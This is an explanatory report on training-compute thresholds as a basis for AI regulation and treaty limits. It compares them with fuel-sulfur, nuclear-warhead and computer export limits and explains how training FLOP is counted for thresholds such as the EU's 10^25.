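# Training compute as a treaty limit: a stable unit for a changing danger

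## What a compute threshold is and what it is meant to catch

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or treaty applies to an AI model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it predicts its training data better. Governments began writing such thresholds into rules in 2023 to single out the few models that might cause large-scale harm. They had no direct way to measure that harm before a model existed. Some proposals for international agreements now use training compute too, either to decide which training runs inspectors should examine or to set a limit that no run may exceed.

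### The unit

Most of the operations in AI training are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. A training run's size is the total number of these operations. The similar-looking FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The law review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the FLOP count to the distance a car has travelled. A slow cluster that runs for a year can perform as many operations as a fast one that runs for a month.

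US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both quantities, setting reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023). A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full theoretical speed, would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

The exponents matter more than the digits in front of them, because each step up is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. For example, 10^26 is ten times 10^25. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 2×10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 (2023) at 2×10^25, four orders of magnitude more.

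Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the scale of 10^25 operations with Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9×10^20 operations, so reaching 10^25 takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or some 4,000 chips for three months. Real training runs never sustain top speed, and at 40 percent of it the same three months would take 10,000 chips. Heim and Koessler estimate the rental cost at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using what they call an optimistic hourly price and leaving out staff and experiments. Most university groups could not afford $7 million, but a funded start-up easily could.

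### The rules that use it

The main rules and proposals, with their status in December 2026, are these.

- The European Union's AI Act. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models "with systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also put a model below the line into the class by its own decision. A second number, 10^23, appears in the guidelines that the Commission explains in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025): above it, a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose in the first place. The duties began on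 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).
- US Executive Order 14110. Developers had to report to the government on models above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if they had trained the model mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House (2025) later confirmed to Congress.
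- The US AI Diffusion Framework. This export rule, which the Commerce Department issued as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), put controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed-weight models. The line was 10^26 operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Its status is odd. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives 15 May 2025 as the main compliance date; two days before it, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies as left to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In February 2026 the Bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review that was to rescind parts of the framework, and in March it withdrew that rule, as the blog Chemical Facility Security News noted in *BIS Withdraws AI Action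 Plan Final Rule* (2026). People often call the framework rescinded. "Abandoned" is closer.
- State laws. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26 and has a start date of January 2027.
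- Treaty proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that wants a halt to the race toward superhuman AI, published a draft agreement in 2025 that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Belfield's plan is milder. It has no fixed ceiling, but national regulators could come to approve the largest runs in advance, and states without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips.

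Every threshold in the enacted rules triggers duties or controls, but none forbids training a model of a given size. A treaty cap would, so an error in the number would be more serious. A reporting rule that covers a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork, but a cap would prevent it from being trained.

### The case for the number, and the reply

Heim and Koessler wrote the fullest defense of compute thresholds, which lists six advantages. Training compute tracks risk, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if they are misused or fail. It is easy to measure from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use. It is hard to game, because with a given method, using less compute produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without weakening it. Developers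 can estimate it before training starts, which they must do anyway to budget for chips. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design or data. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small firms and universities.

Belfield's main argument is about timing. Belfield grants that regulating specific capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. By then someone may have misused or stolen the model. Compute is one of the few things a regulator can know about a model early enough to ask for precautions.

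The reply is that these laws are meant to limit danger, and compute is only a stand-in for it. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler think this criticism lacks nuance about what a threshold is for, but they concede a good deal of it. They argue that training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the imperfections compound. If each were 0.8, and compute were related to risk only through these steps, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. The 0.8 is illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation between capability and risk well enough to give it a figure. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for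 risk", so they want it used only as a first filter, followed by closer tests.

Four of the six advantages (easy to measure, known early, open to outside checks, in step with cost) would hold even if compute had nothing to do with danger. They are reasons to think a compute threshold is easy to administer, but it is worth administering only if compute tracks risk. The claim that compute is hard to game also depends on this link, because avoiding the threshold is harmless only if a model below it really is weaker. Heim and Koessler call the link to risk the most important feature on their list and perhaps the most controversial, and they expect compute to become less useful if the scaling laws, the empirical formulas that relate prediction error to compute, stop holding. Belfield acknowledges that the plan assumes more compute will keep producing better models, and that it loses much of its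 appeal if this assumption fails or if better algorithms greatly cut the compute required.

US federal policy has since moved toward the critics' position, at least on paper. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for a classified benchmarking process to identify "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily, and the order itself does not define the term. This approach lacks the certainty that attracts lawyers to compute thresholds, because a developer can calculate in advance whether a planned run will pass 10^26 but cannot work out how a model will do on a secret test.

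### Two purposes

Some of this dispute is about what a threshold should catch. One possible aim is to find the most advanced models of the day. It makes sense to examine these first, whatever they can do, because nobody has had time to study their abilities. Another aim is to catch every model with a given dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Such a model is dangerous even if many others are more advanced.

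A single threshold might serve both aims at any one moment, but it cannot do so over time. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so a threshold meant to pick out the leaders has to rise. A threshold meant to catch a fixed capability has to fall, because methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. If both thresholds started at 10^25 FLOP, after three years at these rates the first would be about 6×10^26 and the second about 6×10^23, roughly a thousand times lower. The rates are rough and may have changed, but the two thresholds diverge whenever the largest runs are growing and methods are improving.

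The European text mostly serves the first aim. Recital 111, in the European Commission's edition of the act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models have shown, and Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A report for the EU, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, uses the same definition and proposes identifying such models by their scores across a set of benchmarks. By that standard the present threshold of 10^25 is too low. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher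 threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's earlier report, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). For someone with the second aim, the number of models above the threshold is not a reason to raise it, because all of them may be dangerous.

Executive Order 14110 was more mixed. It described the models of concern by what they might do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical or biological weapons, which fits the second aim. But its general threshold of 10^26 was, according to Belfield, larger than any training run so far, so it would have caught only the next generation of leading models. The separate threshold for biological models, a thousand times lower, fits the stated concern better.

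The draft treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 serves only the second aim. Heim and Koessler hold that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should go with higher thresholds, yet the treaty sets the strictest requirement of all at a threshold below the European one. That is consistent if the purpose is to stop anyone from reaching a certain level of capability, because the ceiling must then be well below that level.

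Even the second kind of line may not keep falling forever. How much harm a capability can do also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves. A model that finds software flaws is less of a threat once defenders have used similar models to fix most of them. Heim and Koessler include such adaptation among the factors that affect where the threshold should be set. But it doesn't justify keeping the number constant, because nothing makes society adapt at the same pace as algorithms improve.

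### The comparison with older treaties

Supporters of compute limits often use arms control as a model. Belfield bases one proposed institution on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and another on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the largest training runs, like nuclear programs, need rare equipment and large, visible buildings. Others cite limits on warheads or on the sulfur in ship fuel, where states agreed on a quantity and then held each other to it.

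The comparison raises three questions:

- Is the unit clear, so that two honest parties counting the same training run would arrive at the same figure?
- Can it be checked by a state that does not trust the one doing the counting?
- Does it keep its relation to the harm for as long as the treaty lasts?

For sulfur, chemistry determines the last of these. Burning a gram of it at sea produces about two grams of sulfur dioxide in any ship and any year, but the model a developer can train with 10^25 FLOP depends on the year.

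## What made limits on warheads and fuel sulfur work

The limit on sulfur in ship fuel does well on all three questions. The main treaties on nuclear warheads relied on counting rules that often gave a figure different from the real number, even though warheads are separate objects and seem just as easy to limit. An early limit on missile launchers and a US limit on exported computers used clear numbers, but those numbers stopped reflecting the danger.

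### Sulfur in ship fuel

Annex VI of MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, limits sulfur as a percentage of the fuel's mass. The limit was 4.50 percent until 2012 and 3.50 percent until 2020, and it has been 0.50 percent since then, according to the *Kenya National Guideline for Implementation of IMO2020*. In emission control areas, which are mostly coastal waters, the limit is 0.10 percent and did not change in 2020, according to MarineLink's *Bunker Delivery Note Amendments Enter into Force*. Governments adopted the schedule in October 2008, more than eleven years before the 0.50 percent limit took effect.

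Burning joins each sulfur atom, with a mass of about 32 units, to two oxygen atoms of about 16 units each, so the sulfur dioxide produced has about twice the mass of the sulfur in the fuel. A tonne of fuel at 0.50 percent holds 5 kilograms of sulfur and yields about 10 kilograms of sulfur dioxide, no matter who burns it or when. At the old limit of 3.50 percent, a tonne yielded about 70 kilograms, and at the limit for control areas it yields about 2. A more efficient engine burns less fuel on the same voyage, but each tonne still yields the same amount of sulfur dioxide.

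The cap on fuel sulfur limits the pollution per tonne of fuel, which is not quite the same as limiting the harm. Ten kilograms of sulfur dioxide damage health more near a port city than in the middle of the Pacific, a difference that the stricter limit in control areas roughly addresses. The harm also depends on how much fuel the world's ships burn, which the cap does not limit.

Even this unit needs an agreed margin for error, because two laboratories that test the same fuel will get slightly different results. The UK P&I Club's *Sulphur 2020 PSC inspections*, a guide from an insurer of shipowners, says this margin lets a sample pass at up to 0.53 percent under the 0.50 limit, and at up to 0.11 percent in control areas. The margin is about 6 percent of the main limit, which is small compared with the sevenfold cut of 2020.

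Checks on fuel sulfur start with the delivery note that every ship of 400 gross tonnage or more must receive with its fuel. According to Australia's maritime regulator, AMSA, the note must include the ship's identity, the port, the date, the fuel's quantity, density and sulfur content, and a signed declaration from the supplier that the fuel is within the limit. Ships also keep an official sample from the delivery. The UK P&I Club explains that if an inspector doubts the note, the port authorities can test that sample and may order the ship to unload the fuel at the next port.

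The sulfur figure on the note sometimes differs from the test result. When it does, the *FAQ* from DNV, a company that certifies ships, advises notifying the state where the ship is registered. That state informs the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, which makes the report public. For practical purposes, the figure on the note remains the legally binding one.

The IMO leaves enforcement to the state where a ship is registered and the states whose ports it visits. Distrust is a much smaller problem than in arms control, because a port state that doubts another country's supervision of its ships can test the fuel in their tanks when they arrive. Inspectors also don't have to prove what a ship burned on the open sea, because since 1 March 2020 ships that rely on low-sulfur fuel to comply have not been allowed to carry fuel for their own use that exceeds the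 sulfur limit.

Some shipowners wanted to keep buying the cheaper high-sulfur fuel, so they fitted scrubbers, which wash sulfur dioxide out of the exhaust before it leaves the funnel. The convention accepts this as an equivalent method, and an amendment in force since January 2019 changed the delivery note to cover such ships, as MarineLink reported. A tonne of fuel at 3.50 percent sulfur yields 70 kilograms of sulfur dioxide, so a scrubber must remove at least 60 kilograms to match fuel at 0.50 percent. The fuel's sulfur content doesn't show how much a ship with a scrubber emits, but regulators could accept the technology because they could measure the sulfur dioxide directly.

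### Counting warheads by the missile

Warheads sit inside the nose of a missile, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted the other's inspectors to examine them closely. Under START I, which they signed in July 1991, each side therefore counted its missiles and bombers, which are easier to observe, and multiplied the number of each type by an agreed number of warheads.

The *START Treaty* (U.S. Department of State) gave each side seven years to come down to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them. The missiles were land-launched intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists 50 American MX missiles in September 1990 as 500 warheads, at ten each, and 500 Minuteman III missiles as 1,500, at three each.

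For a new type of missile, the number was the most reentry vehicles its owner had released in a single flight test. A reentry vehicle is the casing that protects one warhead on its way down through the atmosphere. If a missile went through the motions of releasing a reentry vehicle during a test without letting one go, that also counted as a release.

Another rule stopped a country from testing a large missile with a few warheads and adding more later. For most new types, negotiators took 40 percent of the weight the missile could carry, divided it by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, and rounded down to get the minimum number of warheads it would count as having. For example, a missile that could carry 2,000 kilograms and had flown with 150-kilogram reentry vehicles would count as having at least five warheads, even if no test had used more than three.

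The rules for bombers were much looser. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty let it carry up to 20. A Soviet one counted as eight and could carry 16. These discounts applied to the first 150 such American bombers and the first 180 Soviet ones. At full load, the 150 American bombers could have carried 3,000 cruise missiles but counted as 1,500 warheads. The 1,500 uncounted missiles equaled a quarter of the treaty's 6,000-warhead limit. Bombers without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead each, however many bombs they held.

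The treaty's count could also be too high. By January 1997 Ukraine had sent all its nuclear warheads to Russia, but 1,226 still counted as Ukraine's because the treaty required them to be counted until Ukraine destroyed the missiles and bombers they had belonged to (Arms Control Association, *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces*, 1997).

So START I's figure could be well above or well below the true number of warheads. This mattered less because both governments would reach the same figure from the same evidence. The treaty also limited changes to the number of warheads attributed to each missile type. It banned any increase in that number, any test or deployment of a missile with more warheads than that number, and any missile with more than ten. A country could lower the number for some existing types, but if it removed more than two warheads from a missile, it had to destroy the platform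 that held them and fit a new one. This kept it from quickly putting the warheads back.

### New START and the end of inspections

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, came closer to counting actual warheads. It set limits of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. For missiles, Article III of the *New START Treaty* counted the reentry vehicles actually on them. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes this as a change from START I, which had only assigned a number of warheads to each missile type.

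Inspectors had to be on site to count the warheads a missile actually carried. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). At a missile base, inspectors could count the reentry vehicles on one missile, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *New START Treaty*. The hosts could cover the reentry vehicles, but each needed its own cover, so inspectors could count them without seeing the design.

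These were spot checks on figures that each side had declared. Suppose a government had secretly overloaded one missile in five, and the other side checked one missile at random on each of its ten visits. The chance of finding no overloaded missile would be 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If only one missile in twenty were overloaded, the chance would be about 60 percent. So the inspections were much better at exposing large violations than small ones. This was a reasonable trade-off, because a few extra warheads would not have changed the balance between arsenals of this size.

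New START counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. START I had counted an American bomber equipped for 20 cruise missiles as ten. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the new rule overstated the number of weapons operationally deployed on bombers, but understated the total if warheads stored at an active bomber base count as deployed. Inspections can't settle which count is right, because that depends on how "deployed" is defined.

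The limit also did not cover stored warheads. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) noted that the treaty did not require either country to destroy any warheads, and that it allowed almost as many deployed ones as the Moscow Treaty of 2002. A government could comply by moving warheads from missiles into storage. That option looked more worrying in February 2026, when a senior US official noted that the United States still had non-deployed nuclear capacity it could use if the president decided to.

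The system of checks broke down before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. On 31 January 2023 the US State Department announced that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections, and three weeks later President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would suspend its participation, according to NTI. The legal limits stayed the same, but the evidence of compliance became weaker. *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, from CISAC, a research center at Stanford University, judges the 1,550 limit much harder to monitor without inspections and notifications. In January 2025 the US government assessed that Russia "may have exceeded" that limit during 2024, an assessment that might have been firmer with inspectors at the bases.

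New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed a ten-year term and one extension of up to five years, and the parties had used both. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the main limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. In November, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that their statement set out no steps toward limits.

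### A launcher limit that multiple warheads outgrew

START I counted warheads because an earlier agreement had counted only launchers. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile silos at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could increase its submarine launch tubes from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, if they retired an older launcher for each added tube.

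This was a very good limit by the first two questions. Silos are large and fixed in place, so satellites can photograph them. Submarines are harder to find at sea, but they have to be built and serviced in ports. Neither side had to let the other's inspectors in.

However, a launcher no longer meant one warhead. The number of American missiles had not grown since 1967, but the United States was fitting them with multiple independently targeted reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets (Russian Life, 2007). It had begun to deploy MIRVs by the time the two countries signed SALT I, which did not limit them.

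American forces just before the cuts of the 1990s show the size of the gap. Mehuron's *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal* lists 1,000 ICBMs with 2,450 warheads and 36 missile submarines with 5,760. The submarines had 672 launch tubes, for a total of 1,672 launchers, slightly fewer than the 1,710 of 1972. Those launchers carried 8,210 warheads, almost five each. SALT I had lapsed by then, but this force would still have fitted inside its limits.

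The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* concludes that the Interim Agreement "was not significant as an arms control measure". This is a little harsh, since the freeze stopped a Soviet program that was adding some 200 land-based missiles a year. But the negotiators soon saw that it lacked a limit on MIRV systems. At Vladivostok in 1974, the two sides agreed on a framework that allowed 1,320 of them within a total of 2,400 missiles and bombers, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. START I then counted each missile as carrying an assigned number of warheads, and New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried. Each change brought the counted unit closer to the warhead, the part that does the damage, and the last one made compliance harder to check.

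With inspections gone, the old unit has become attractive again. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, because satellites can count these without inspections and all three countries are already below that number. Lewis accepts that the pledge would not cap warheads or stop China from moving toward parity, but it is meant to buy time for talks. The unit's weakness may not matter much for that purpose, but a lasting limit based on it would have the same gap as SALT I.

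Counting warheads also leaves a gap, because the same warhead does more damage to a protected target if it lands closer. Destroying a missile silo takes very high blast pressure. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of its power, so halving a warhead's miss distance helps as much as making it eight times more powerful. A fuze that adjusts the height of the explosion has a similar effect, because it can make up for part of an error in the missile's path. Neither improvement adds a warhead to the count, and both START I and New START generally permitted modernization. These improvements make little difference against a city, because the target is so large. But a government that fears a first strike on its silos has reason to worry about accuracy as well as numbers.

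### A computer limit that the market overtook

US export controls on computers resembled compute thresholds more closely, because they too used a threshold based on operations. They used a machine's speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas a compute threshold uses the total number of operations. Exporters calculated the speed from the machine's design with a standard formula. Above a certain speed, a sale to some countries needed a license, because the government feared that fast computers would help other states develop weapons.

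The limit kept changing even though the unit was clear. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994), the Commerce Department office then in charge, redefined "supercomputer" in February 1994. Its *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the limits for two groups of countries. *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), from its successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security, reported a much larger increase. These limits had different legal effects, so they do not form a single series, but every change was an increase.

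| Date of rule | What the limit governed | Old limit (MTOPS) | New limit (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | Definition of a supercomputer | 195 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| August 1999 | License exception, Tier 2 countries | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 times |
| August 1999 | License exception, Tier 3 countries | 7,000 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| December 2003 | General control level | 28,000 | 190,000 | 6.8 times |

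After the last of these changes, a company could send a computer of 190,000 MTOPS without a license to any country not under embargo or sanctions. That machine was more than 120 times as fast as the slowest computer that counted as a supercomputer under the 1994 definition.

A computer of 1,500 MTOPS could do the same weapons calculations in 2003 as in 1994. But by 2003 so many computers were faster that requiring a license at that level would have burdened ordinary trade and kept very little from a determined buyer, who could also connect several permitted machines to work on one problem. The government kept raising the limit to single out unusually fast computers, which released machines it had earlier thought worth controlling. A compute threshold meant both to find the most advanced systems and to catch a fixed capability faces the same conflict.

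In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. The new limit was 0.75 of these units. The change carried out a December 2005 decision of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls.

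The Wassenaar governments agreed to raise the performance limit in December 2009, according to a rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and raised it again in 2015, according to the *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* rule. A better formula could rank computers more sensibly, but newer computers would still be faster.

### Which property mattered in each case

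The sulfur limit worked mainly because the sulfur content of fuel had a steady relation to pollution. Governments therefore changed the number only when they wanted cleaner air, never because a given percentage of sulfur had begun to cause a different amount of pollution. The cheap test and ships' visits to port made the limit enforceable, but an equally cheap test of something unrelated to pollution would not have reduced it.

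The warhead limits in START I and New START worked because each side could check the other's compliance. Negotiators accepted a count that differed from the real number of warheads, sometimes by more than a thousand, because the other side could confirm it. New START's limit lost much of its value after inspections stopped and Russia suspended its participation, although it stayed in force until 2026. The warhead count was less closely related to harm than fuel sulfur was, but that relation changed slowly, partly because START I prohibited the most obvious way to change it.

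The launcher and computer limits both had a clear unit, and launchers were easier to check than anything in the later treaties. Both limits still stopped working as intended once technology changed what their numbers represented. Under SALT I, each launcher became more dangerous, so the limit became too loose. The computer limit covered more and more ordinary machines until the government raised it. A fixed compute threshold could have both problems at once, becoming too loose as methods improve and covering more ordinary training runs as runs grow.

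START I offers a partial remedy. Nature does not fix the number of warheads on a missile, so the treaty used rules to limit it. This was possible because a country has to test a new arrangement of warheads in flight, where the other side can watch. A developer who finds a better way to train a model, however, can test it inside an ordinary data center.

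## How training compute is counted

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run either from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Two honest developers would probably get similar totals for the same run if they agreed on which operations to include. The arithmetic is simple with either method, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding which operations belong to the model.

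### Counting from the model's design

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model multiplies the numbers that represent it by the model's parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token. This calculation, called the forward pass, predicts the next token.

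In training, the computer then compares the prediction with the real next token and works back through the model's layers to find out how to improve the parameters. This backward pass involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on each parameter. The other finds how the error depends on the numbers each layer received from the layer before it, which the computer needs in order to continue to the earlier layers. Together they take 4N operations, so the forward and backward passes take 6N. For D training tokens, the total is:

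C ≈ 6 × N × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula, as do Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. The study adds that a frozen parameter, one the developer leaves unchanged, takes four operations per token instead of six. The computer still has to pass the error back through the parameter but doesn't need to calculate how to adjust it.

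Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion and by 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

The simple formula leaves out the operations that relate the tokens of a text to one another, which increase with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues included them in a detailed count and got 4.06×10^25. The simple formula's result is about 6 percent lower. The gap is small because most of Llama's training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, and only about 5 percent of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. A developer training a model mainly on very long texts would need the detailed count.

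The Commission's test for when the simple formula is accurate enough seems to contain a mistake. It compares the number of parameters with one-twelfth of the length of the text, so a model with a billion parameters would pass even if each text were a billion tokens long. The test should use the model's width (the number of values that represent each token, usually in the thousands) instead of the number of parameters.

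### Counting from the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or the results of other calculations. Erben and colleagues give a utilization range of 20 to 60 percent for training language models.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. Meta's model card reports 30.84 million chip-hours, equal to about 78 days with all 16,384 chips running. That is 1.11×10^11 chip-seconds, enough for 1.10×10^26 operations at peak speed. At 40 percent utilization, the middle of the range, the total is 4.4×10^25 FLOP. This is 16 percent above the simple formula's result and 8 percent above the detailed count.

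Someone who knew the chip-hours for Meta's training run but not the utilization could only estimate its compute at between 2.2×10^25 and 6.6×10^25 operations. Even the low estimate is more than twice the European threshold. Meta knows the utilization, so it can give a far more precise figure.

The two methods are not fully independent. Developers often calculate utilization by dividing the number of tokens processed per second by the number the chips could process at peak speed. Calculating that peak number requires an estimate of the model's operations per token, so a hardware estimate that uses this utilization figure partly repeats the first method. Records of chip activity would be a better check.

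Such records also include work that the 6ND formula leaves out. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform about 8ND operations, a third more than the formula gives. The Commission does not require developers to count this extra work.

### How closely the two estimates agree

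Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The study cites earlier research in which they differed by at most a factor of two, but with a standard deviation of 0.68, some of the 23 pairs probably differed by more than that.

The study proposes that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower one. An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which would be about 1.17 times the lower one. The difference is trivial, but a treaty would have to specify which mean to use.

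The Commission accepts a single estimate by any method if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 9×10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that took 1.1×10^25, and stay under the European threshold of 10^25. By comparison, the margin for fuel sulfur is about 6 percent.

For regulation, Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method, because it is simple and reveals little about the model's design. It works best when the law counts everything the chips do. If the law excludes some kinds of work, developers have to separate them out, which utilization records don't allow when several processes share a chip. With the design method, developers can assign operations to each training technique, but this requires details they may want to keep secret.

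### Which operations count

Erben and colleagues propose counting an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The European Commission uses a broader rule for the 10^25 threshold, under which developers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For a model without systemic risk, however, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The same training run can therefore have different totals for the 10^23 and 10^25 thresholds.

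Differences in numerical precision are fairly easy to handle. A chip can usually perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, because 8-bit numbers are shorter. Both the study and the Commission count every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. The study does this because precision makes only a marginal difference to a model's capability when the number of operations is the same. The developer still has to use the peak speed for the right number format in the hardware formula, because confusing the two formats would change the result by a factor of two.

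Training compute can also be counted for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many subnetworks but use only a few of them for each token, so N should include only the active parameters, which are the ones the chips compute with. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct total is 3.6×10^24 FLOP. Using all the parameters would give 5.4×10^25 FLOP, 15 times the correct total.

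Training compute is harder to count for one-bit networks, which restrict most parameters to two values so that additions can replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient in the formula could fall from 6 to 0.16. They divide 6 by 38 because the energy needed for one multiplication and one addition is about 38 times lower in a one-bit network (0.20 picojoules) than in an ordinary 16-bit network (7.66 picojoules).

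That is a measure of energy, although the study recommends counting the operations actually performed. The study also describes the new coefficient as an estimate for running the network, whereas the 6 in the original formula covers training. If regulators used the new coefficient for training anyway, the count for a run the size of Llama's would fall from 3.8×10^25 to about 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

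A developer whose network did most of its arithmetic on whole numbers could also argue that those operations were not FLOP and so did not count toward the limit. Executive Order 14110 avoided this problem by counting both integer and floating-point operations.

Neither the study nor the Commission counts failed experiments. Developers run many smaller experiments before a large training run. What they learn may make the final model much better, but the operations used in those experiments do not train it. The Commission also leaves out tests of the finished model if they are used only to diagnose it.

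Merged models raise a larger problem. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a single mixture-of-experts model. They recommend counting only the part with the most training compute, which gives 10^25, because the combination may mostly draw on abilities the parts already had. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined parameters, which would give 10^26. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, the merged model would reach the European threshold but not exceed it.

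### Data from other models, and from the model itself

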